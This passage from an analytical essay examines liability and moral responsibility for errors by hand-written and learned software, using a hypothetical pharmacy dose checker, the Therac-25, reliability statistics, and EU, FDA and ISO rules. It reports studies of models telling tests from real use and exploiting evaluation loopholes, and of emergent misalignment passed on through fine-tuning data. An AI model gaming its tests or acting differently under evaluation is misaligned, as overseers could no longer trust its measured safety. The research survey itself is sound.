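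### How software makers have limited their liability

Customers usually accept a software firm's "as is" terms and liability cap by clicking a button. The law limits such terms. In England, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

A customer who tries to avoid the licence by suing in negligence meets another obstacle. Courts in England and the US generally don't compensate financial loss in negligence unless it results from injury or property damage, though there are exceptions, such as some cases of careless professional advice. This rule doesn't prevent a claim if the dose checker injures a patient. But if the checker wrongly blocks thousands of safe prescriptions and the pharmacy chain loses £50,000 in sales, the chain will usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which contains the supplier's disclaimers.

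Most software errors cause financial loss rather than physical injury, so these two rules have probably protected software makers more than any argument about unpredictability. Strict product liability could help people who are physically injured, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product at all. That dispute did not affect the Therac-25's patients, because its software was part of a machine.

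### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, when most commercial software was hand-written, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the same barriers for machine learning in 2022.

Nissenbaum calls one barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who is to blame for the result. One person wrote the Therac-25's software, but some of the code came from earlier machines that AECL had developed with a French company. Other people decided to remove the interlocks. On the day of the first accident in Tyler, the hospital's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken.

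Another barrier is that people treat bugs as a fact of life for which nobody is at fault. Leveson and Turner agree that there is "always another software bug", but they conclude that a maker who knows this has to design the machine so that a single software error cannot cause a catastrophe.

The third barrier is blaming the computer as if it were a person who had done wrong. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office did the opposite and blamed people for the computer's errors. Either way, the organisation that chose to rely on the computer avoids scrutiny. Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability, where a firm keeps the rights to a program and its profits but uses the licence to disclaim responsibility for any harm the program causes.

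None of these barriers depends on randomness or learning. But learned systems may make the excuse that errors are inevitable more persuasive, because a developer can often truthfully say that it knows of no way to eliminate failures.

### A bug and a learned error

A bug is a departure from what a program is supposed to do, and a programmer can usually correct it once somebody finds it. AECL fixed the counter fault by having the program store a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 each time. Anyone who reads the new code can confirm that this counter will never return to zero.

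Nobody can do the same for the language model that failed to halve a dose. Stanford says the harm may not be traceable to "a single line of code". The supplier could train the model on more examples of patients with weak kidneys, and tests might then show the failure rate falling from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. But the supplier could not locate the original error or be sure that the extra training had not introduced another.

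The difference is smaller before anyone has found the error. Investigators never established which faults caused three of the six Therac-25 overdoses. AECL later paid a consultant to read the most safety-critical parts of the code. In two functions, the consultant found no path that led to an error but still could not be confident they were reliable, partly because the code was so complex.

Many failures of ordinary software occur even though the program follows its specification. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents up to 1993 came from faulty requirements, such as a condition that nobody had thought to include. If the dosing guide left out patients with weak kidneys, a rule table that followed it perfectly would still overdose them. But somebody could find the omission and add the missing sentence to the guide.

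Someone injured by a learned system will less often be able to point to a specific mistake, such as a bug, and will more often have to criticise how the firm tested the system, what it used it for and what backup it provided. But Leveson and Turner make much the same criticisms of AECL, which removed the interlocks, left software out of its safety analysis and failed to follow up reports of injuries. They consider the particular coding error less important than the unsafe overall design. A firm that gave a learned system sole control of a radiation beam would be open to the same criticism, even if nobody could explain why the system had failed.

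## Which failures of a learned system can be predicted?

A firm that can't read a learned system's rules has to test it, so it's fair to blame the firm for failures that testing could have revealed. Whether testing could have revealed a failure depends on what the firm was supposed to predict. The supplier of the dose checker might try to predict a particular wrong output, such as a double dose for one patient on one afternoon; the failure rate, such as one wrong answer in 20,000; or the kinds of wrong output, such as doses calculated without accounting for weak kidneys or with pounds mistaken for kilograms.

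Developers can often predict how frequently a learned system will fail, but usually not which particular outputs will be wrong. They can also anticipate most kinds of failure, because these are familiar, but occasionally a new kind turns up that nobody had thought to test for.

### A hundred errors that nobody can name in advance

Suppose the supplier has retrained the dose checker, which now gets 1 answer in 20,000 wrong, and the chain's pharmacists ask it for two million answers a year. The supplier should expect 2,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 100 wrong answers a year. If the errors are independent, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20.

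The supplier still can't identify any of the hundred wrong answers in advance. Each answer has a 99.995% chance of being right, so the best guess about any single answer is that it is right. Someone who guessed this for all two million answers would be correct 99.995% of the time and would miss every error.

The yearly total is harder to predict if the errors share a cause. Suppose most of them come from one unusual abbreviation for kidney disease. If a large group of pharmacies starts using that abbreviation, the total could jump from 100 to 1,000 without any change to the checker. But once somebody finds the shared cause, individual errors become easier to predict, because the supplier can search for the abbreviation and stop those answers before anyone relies on them.

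### How many clean tests are enough?

A run of tests without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If the checker fails with probability p on each test, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that gives a clean run only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

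| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 100 |

A supplier whose checker passes 3,000 tests without an error therefore can't rule out nearly 2,000 wrong doses a year. Passing them all also does little to distinguish good checkers from worse ones. A checker that fails once in 20,000 answers has an 86% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and one that fails four times as often has a 55% chance.

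Passing 60,000 tests is much harder. A checker with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 20,000 would make three errors on average in a test of that size, and would make none only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of making no errors, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 87,000. If the supplier decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 95,000 tests to support the same claim.

For the dose checker, a computer can compare every answer with the dosing rule, so running 60,000 tests takes little work. Testing a system that summarises patients' histories takes far longer, because somebody has to read each summary. At two minutes each, 60,000 summaries take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, the old tests don't directly measure the new model's failure rate.

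### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose the checker passes 60,000 tests, all on notes without abbreviations. In the pharmacies, 5% of notes contain abbreviations, and the checker gets 1 in 100 of those wrong. These notes alone give an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000, or 1,000 errors a year, which is ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Another million tests on notes without abbreviations would not have revealed the problem.

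*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found a similar problem when language models predicted facts about people or things from other information about them. Good results on the facts researchers had checked often did not carry over to a fact they hadn't checked. The paper recommends testing a model on the specific task it will do rather than on the general subject.

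Rewording a task can also make a system less accurate, at least on some tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. A language model rewrote each task in five ways to imitate how people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words but the same content. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Several models did much worse on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The paper suggests that the airline's booking system leaves an agent few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search.

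Even realistic test cases may not be enough to predict the failures of the most capable general models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its measured failure rate may be too low however many tests it passes.

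The supplier could avoid much of this difficulty by running the checker in real pharmacies for a few months before anyone relies on it. Pharmacists would still work out doses themselves, and the supplier would compare the checker's answers with theirs. This would test the checker on real notes, although pharmacists might type their notes differently once they depended on it.

### Right once and right every time

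Developers often report how many questions a model gets right on a single try. A pharmacy chain also needs to know whether the checker will be right every time pharmacists ask about the same kind of patient.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into families of four closely related ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it was right consistently, across repeated tries and related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

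Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a customer who needs all four answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The results are more informative about the kinds of failure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A pharmacy chain that wants its checker to read patients' weights from photographed forms therefore has good reason to test that step separately.

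Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of agents built on 15 models. They ran each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks five times, with the temperature at zero wherever users could set it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent.

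Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, released in May 2026. Accuracy had risen steadily over two years of releases, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, though some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from repeatedly failing the same tasks. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so an agent in a real business could be considerably more or less consistent.

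A single successful demonstration is therefore poor evidence that an agent will succeed again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs for this reason, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It also advises firms to set the minimum acceptable results before testing starts, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

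### Can anyone pick out the wrong answers?

If a system could flag the answers it was likely to get wrong, a person could check only those. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, then measured the calibration and discrimination of these scores. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures.

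An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail. If it reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 80 of them, its calibration is perfect, but its scores are useless for finding the 20 failures. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better calibrated, but their discrimination had not noticeably improved and in some of the most recent had got worse. Most models could still raise their accuracy a little by skipping the tasks where their confidence was low. On the airline tasks, discrimination had generally improved, but it had started so low that most models' confidence scores were still no better than chance for deciding which tasks to skip.

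Outside predictors can do better than this. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They ran 15 language models on the questions, then trained a separate statistical model to predict from the ratings alone whether each language model would answer a question correctly.

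AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does knowing only the model's overall accuracy, because that gives every question the same probability. Perfect prediction scores 1. The predictor averaged 0.84 on familiar types of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. Its predicted success rates were off by about 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

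This is good evidence that failures on single questions are not random. But the language models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and many failed often. Rare errors are much harder to catch. Suppose the dose checker's supplier had a predictor with an AUROC of 0.84 and used it to flag the riskiest tenth of the answers. If the risk scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the flagged answers would include about 55 of the year's 100 errors. The pharmacists would have to check 200,000 flagged answers to find them, or about 3,600 for each error. That may be worthwhile when an error can kill someone, but most pharmacists would never find an error among the flagged answers they checked.

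Prediction is weaker still when nobody has tried any model on the task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) ranked tasks from 17 benchmarks by predicted difficulty, using only features of their text. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, was 0.40 when the predictor had learned from similar tasks and 0.23 on an unfamiliar benchmark. Both results are better than ranking tasks by length, which gave about 0.1, but neither is good enough for a supplier to safely decide which patients to exclude.

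### Emergent misalignment, a failure found by accident

A failure rate covers only the failures that somebody counts. The dose checker's supplier counts wrong doses, so it would not notice if the checker also began giving pharmacists malicious advice about their personal lives. Researchers have produced failures much like this one.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behaviour across a broad range of subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but they also behaved in toxic ways when people asked them general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest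 in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later reported the same effect after training on incorrect answers. To check whether safety training was responsible, the researchers also tried a version of GPT-4o that had never had any, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

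The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment seem not to have expected it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues found it by accident, and that later work often treated it as unexpected. An account of surprise given after the event is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, but if Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, they were evidently not testing for it.

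Li and colleagues argue that the effect is nevertheless predictable. For 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how close each prompt was to the average training example in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the higher its answer tended to score. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with about −0.07 for the original models.

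The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well a single answer could be predicted. Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out individual differences, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though they found the pattern in many layers. They also already knew that emergent misalignment existed. Ranking prompts by how badly a fine-tuned model is likely to answer them, as their method does, is different from foreseeing in 2024 that training on insecure code could make a model toxic.

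*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment before training, from the training data, the model and the situation in which someone will test it. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance, which is a low bar. But even rough forecasts could help a developer decide which data to inspect or leave out.

### What a developer could have found out

Emergent misalignment was easy to detect with the right questions, and according to Li and colleagues, the original test set contained only eight. A developer who had fine-tuned a model on insecure code could have discovered the problem with little testing and without understanding the model's internal workings. But the developer would have had to ask a coding model about subjects other than code. 60,000 tests of the model's programming alone could have revealed a great deal about insecure code without producing one toxic answer.

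The same test is much easier to think of now. One dataset that Li and colleagues used consists of bad medical advice, so a supplier that fine-tunes a dose checker on pharmacy texts has a reason to check those texts for wrong advice and to try the finished model on unrelated questions. Whether a supplier was careless to skip such a test will depend partly on the date, since a failure that surprised specialists in early 2025 was well known by the end of 2026.

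Inspecting the training data is not always enough to predict a failure. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A developer who read that data line by line would have found only harmless-looking numbers, but could have caught the problem by asking the trained model general questions.

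A developer cannot write a specific test for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. The developer may still notice one by asking the system questions well outside its intended use, or by releasing it to a few customers first and reading their complaints. Neither method gives a failure rate for such failures, because the rule of three applies only when somebody has decided beforehand what counts as a failure.

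## Do safety rules treat learned and ordinary software differently?

Safety regulators decide in advance which failures a firm must look for and how thoroughly. Some have written extra rules for AI, while others apply the same rules to any program that does the same job. The extra rules seldom depend on whether a system's output is random, and they generally require firms to do more when a system is unpredictable.

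### The EU's test is inference

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems". *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the Act's definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after release, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

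Most of these elements exclude very little software. A program is autonomous enough if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. The definition makes adaptiveness optional by using the word "may". It therefore relies mainly on inference to exclude software. The guidelines interpret inference broadly, to include how developers built the system, whether by machine learning or by encoding knowledge for it to reason with. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding rules, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

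Chance plays no part in this test. A deterministic X-ray classifier is an AI system, while a hand-written lottery program is not.

The guidelines do not cleanly separate learned programs from hand-written ones. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although human experts supplied all the rules. Yet a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that also use predefined rules. A dose checker with a short rule table is probably outside the Act, but one that chains hundreds of rules about interacting medicines might be covered. The guidelines also list search as an AI technique but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves.

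Statistical formulas are harder to classify. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. It learns its weights from past cases, much like the spam filter that the guidelines give as an example of AI. Yet the guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", saying that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, which they define as involving no learning at any stage. A lender could read this as exempting its credit-scoring formula, while a rejected borrower could reply that the exclusion covers only tools for speeding up calculations. The answer matters because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses.

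The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025) that the guidelines were unclear, and the final text of July still has the same problems. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. A court could simplify matters by asking whether a person wrote the rule that produced the output, but the Act's recital expressly includes some systems that reason from knowledge people encoded.

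### High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028

Software faces few legal consequences just for being an AI system. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The dose checker is probably one of those products. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that these duties address.

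Systems already on the market when the duties start don't have to meet them in full until their design changes significantly. This is understandable, but it gives suppliers a reason to keep an old model when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

Since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider that never intended such output can still break the ban if the output was a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards were missing. The recital doesn't define "reproducible" for a system that draws its output at random. It presumably means that users can obtain such material repeatedly, because if it meant the identical image, a provider could escape the ban by leaving the randomness on.

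### US medical devices

The FDA regulates software by its medical purpose, so both hand-written and learned programs can be medical devices, though some tools, such as certain limited decision aids, are exempt. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, uses an international scale that grades software from I to IV by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines diagnosis or treatment. Both versions of the dose checker would get the same grade.

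The paper distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. The examples of locked algorithms include look-up tables and complex classifiers, so a rule table and a fixed neural network belong to the same group. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so it may give a different result for the same input after an update.

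A language model with fixed parameters and a temperature of 1 is neither locked nor adaptive, because its answers vary but it doesn't learn from use. For years this gap in the categories had little practical effect. In November 2024, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, none of them adaptive or generative.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect safety. This is a problem for products that improve through retraining. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to get a plan for specified changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the plan's three parts: the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can cover updates that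 the software makes automatically as well as those that people carry out. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps this basic structure, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

The dose checker's supplier might plan to retrain the model every three months on new pharmacy notes and release each version only if it makes no errors in 60,000 fresh tests. If the FDA authorized that plan, the supplier could make these updates without asking again. Extending the checker from adults to children would need a new review unless the plan covered that change. If the supplier released a version that failed the test, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to seize it.

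A plan like this needs a limit on retries. A version that errs once in 20,000 answers has a 5% chance of passing the test. But if the supplier trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh notes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Congress made these plans available for devices generally, so a maker of hand-written software could use one too. The FDA's guidance, however, deals specifically with AI.

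Generative AI has brought randomness into the discussion. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that manufacturers may intend generative devices to give different outputs for the same input, whereas other AI models are generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. It also warns that a device able to handle many tasks may have no clear limits on its intended use, which makes its risk hard to grade. In its questions to an advisory committee that year, the FDA suggested that monitoring these devices after sale may be particularly important because they are "non-deterministic".

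In August 2026 the FDA published another discussion paper. It contains 26 questions and no rules (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

Monitoring the dose checker in use makes sense as a replacement for some testing only if a person or another program can catch its errors before a patient takes the medicine. The statistical case for monitoring is that if pharmacists ask for two million answers a year, they produce 60,000 real cases in about 11 days, and those cases are more representative than any test set. But somebody has to check the answers, and a dose checker that errs once in 20,000 answers would give about three wrong doses in those 11 days.

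The paper also raises the possibility that developers of general-purpose models could file information about them with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the firm selling the medical device would still have to show independently that the device is safe. The supplier of the dose checker could not pass that duty to the firm whose model it rents.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading generative AI medical devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither criterion involves randomness. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing views on how to proceed.

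### Cars that work as built and still crash

Car engineers use two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation.

If a car's emergency braking system fails to stop for a pedestrian because a software bug blocked the signal to the brakes, ISO 26262 covers the failure. If every part worked but the camera system didn't recognise a person pushing a bicycle in low sun, ISO 21448 covers it. Engineers following ISO 21448 identify situations in which the system could be dangerous, reduce the risk in those they know about, and search for others. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

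ISO 21448 is useful for learned systems because an engineer can apply it without finding a broken part. But it isn't an AI standard. A radar system with entirely hand-written rules can also be inadequate in heavy rain. (A later document, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.)

The distinction is harder to apply to the two dose checkers. The missing row in the rule table is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, but the language model's wrong dose is closer to the camera that misses the cyclist. No component of the model has broken, so a supplier who looked only for malfunctions might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

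### A longer list of risks, or the same duties?

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists differences between AI and traditional software. Training data may become outdated or may not represent the setting where people use the system. Large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are harder to predict. AI systems may need more frequent maintenance, and their opacity makes results harder to reproduce. Developers also have less mature testing standards and find it harder to decide what to test.

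The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appears to have taken the opposite position. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring (2023) argue on the agency's behalf that AI is a type of software, and that its makers owe customers the same attention to security throughout its life as makers of other software do. They accept that some attacks are specific to AI, such as altering images so that a classifier mislabels them.

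These positions are compatible because NIST describes what makes the engineering harder, while CISA describes who has to do it. A firm can accept every difference on NIST's list and still owe its customers secure software. Those differences are also partly matters of degree, since the makers of the Therac-25 had trouble predicting failures and deciding what to test even though its program was written by hand.

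In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covered both a spreadsheet of hand-chosen formulas and a neural network, because either could mislead a bank that trusted its estimates too much. The regulators expected banks to have people independent of a model's developers check it, even if the bank bought the model from a vendor.

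### Who has to do what before anyone is hurt

| Rules | Who acts | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Manage risks, test accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, monitor after sale |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | Follow instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor, keep logs |
| US medical-device law | Manufacturer | Show safety before sale, follow any authorised change plan |
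| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Car makers and suppliers | Analyse hazards, test for malfunctions and for inadequate performance |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Bank | Independent validation, continued monitoring, records of models in use |

Human oversight is probably the weakest of these precautions when errors are rare. A pharmacist who handles 100 of the checker's answers a day would see an error about once in 200 working days, and could easily stop checking for them. The pharmacy chain would do better to have a separate program recalculate every dose that a written rule can determine, and to keep logs that let the supplier search for similar errors once somebody finds one. Those logs could also matter in court, where a breach of a safety rule may help an injured patient prove a defect.

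## Can unpredictable behaviour leave nobody morally responsible?

Suppose the dose checker's supplier followed every safety rule and tested the system thoroughly, and the pharmacy chain supervised it properly, but a patient still got a double dose because of an error nobody had seen before. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame in such cases, and that they will become more common as more machines learn.

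### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because the operator could learn from the manual what to expect. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

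Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. So when it does something that nobody could predict or control, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this delay, even if it can prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. Matthias therefore concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible for it. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler programs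 cannot handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

The claim that makers lack knowledge and control rests on a history of programming in which the programmer gives up a little more of both at each step. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program, explain it and correct it. In a rule-based expert system, the programmer no longer decides the order in which the rules run, but can still read and change each rule. A neural network has no readable rules, so its developer can only test it.

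Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, reduces the developer's control further if the machine keeps learning in use. Test results then apply only to the machine as it was when tested. Mistakes are also unavoidable, because the machine learns by trying things that may not work. In genetic programming, a computer varies and selects programs until one performs the task, so the developer doesn't write the program. Some machines also act where their makers can't see them, so a maker may learn of a fault too late to step in.

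Matthias is wrong that errors in hand-written programs "can always be identified, isolated and fixed", since half of the Therac-25 overdoses remain unexplained. Not every learned system goes through all the later steps, either. The dose checker's language model is a neural network, but its weights stay fixed while pharmacists use it.

### Sparrow's robot bomber

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war. Its example is an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has a reason for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

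Sparrow finds nobody to charge in the pilot's place. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but not if they had warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. Blaming them for choices they built the aircraft to make for itself would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

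People often cite Sparrow and Matthias together, but Sparrow's responsibility gap appears when a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and desires, not when it is merely unpredictable. Sparrow writes that "mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy". If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict it, the officer who uses it may well be responsible, as an officer is when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow compares machines that act on their own beliefs and desires to child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them, and says the weapons of 2007 were not yet like this.

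The dose checker is much more like artillery than like a child soldier. Its supplier therefore cannot use Sparrow's argument as an excuse and would have to rely on Matthias's.

### Choosing to release it

The most common reply to Matthias is that someone who has no control when harm occurs may have had control earlier, when they started the process that led to it. Philosophers call this tracing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates it with a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure or know that one would come within minutes, but they knew the risk and chose to drive.

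The chapter argues that someone who uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon is in the same position. They can't predict when or where it will hit a cyclist or kill a civilian, but they can and should foresee that kind of accident.

Matthias half accepts this in a footnote, writing that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it is highly relevant to whether anybody is to blame for the executive's wait. In another footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But the driver with epilepsy also has only a statistical prediction, and that is enough to make driving reckless if the risk is high.

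Tracing works only if the person could have known about the risk at the earlier time. A driver who has their first seizure at the wheel is not to blame for the crash. A developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code before anyone had reported emergent misalignment was in much the same position. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

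Taking a known risk can also be the right decision. Suppose pharmacists working alone would get 1 dose in 5,000 wrong, which is 400 errors in two million doses a year, while the checker makes 100. When the supplier releases the checker, it knows that some patients will get wrong doses, but also that there will be 300 fewer wrong doses a year. The chapter says that people who take risks accept that they may be penalised if things go wrong. That seems too harsh on the supplier if it had no reasonable way to make the checker safer. Tracing shows who made the decision and should explain it, but they deserve blame only if the decision was bad.

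The chapter describes the user as the most obvious culprit, which is more convincing when the user is a military commander than when the user is a pharmacist. Rane argues that people cannot instinctively foresee harmful AI behaviour. They are good at guessing what other people will do, and this misleads them when a machine sounds human. Developers could learn much more by testing, but they currently have little incentive to do so. This suggests tracing many errors past the pharmacist to the supplier and the model developer.

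A duty is also fair only if a person can carry it out. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Expecting a pharmacist to notice the one wrong answer in 20,000 is not much more realistic.

### Partial and shared control

Control comes in degrees, but Matthias treats it as something a person either has enough of or doesn't. In an example from the Cambridge chapter, a soldier approves a drone strike because the drone has identified a terror suspect, but the drone is defective and the strike kills someone else. The soldier is less responsible than if they had shot the wrong person with a pistol, but still bears some responsibility for giving the order.

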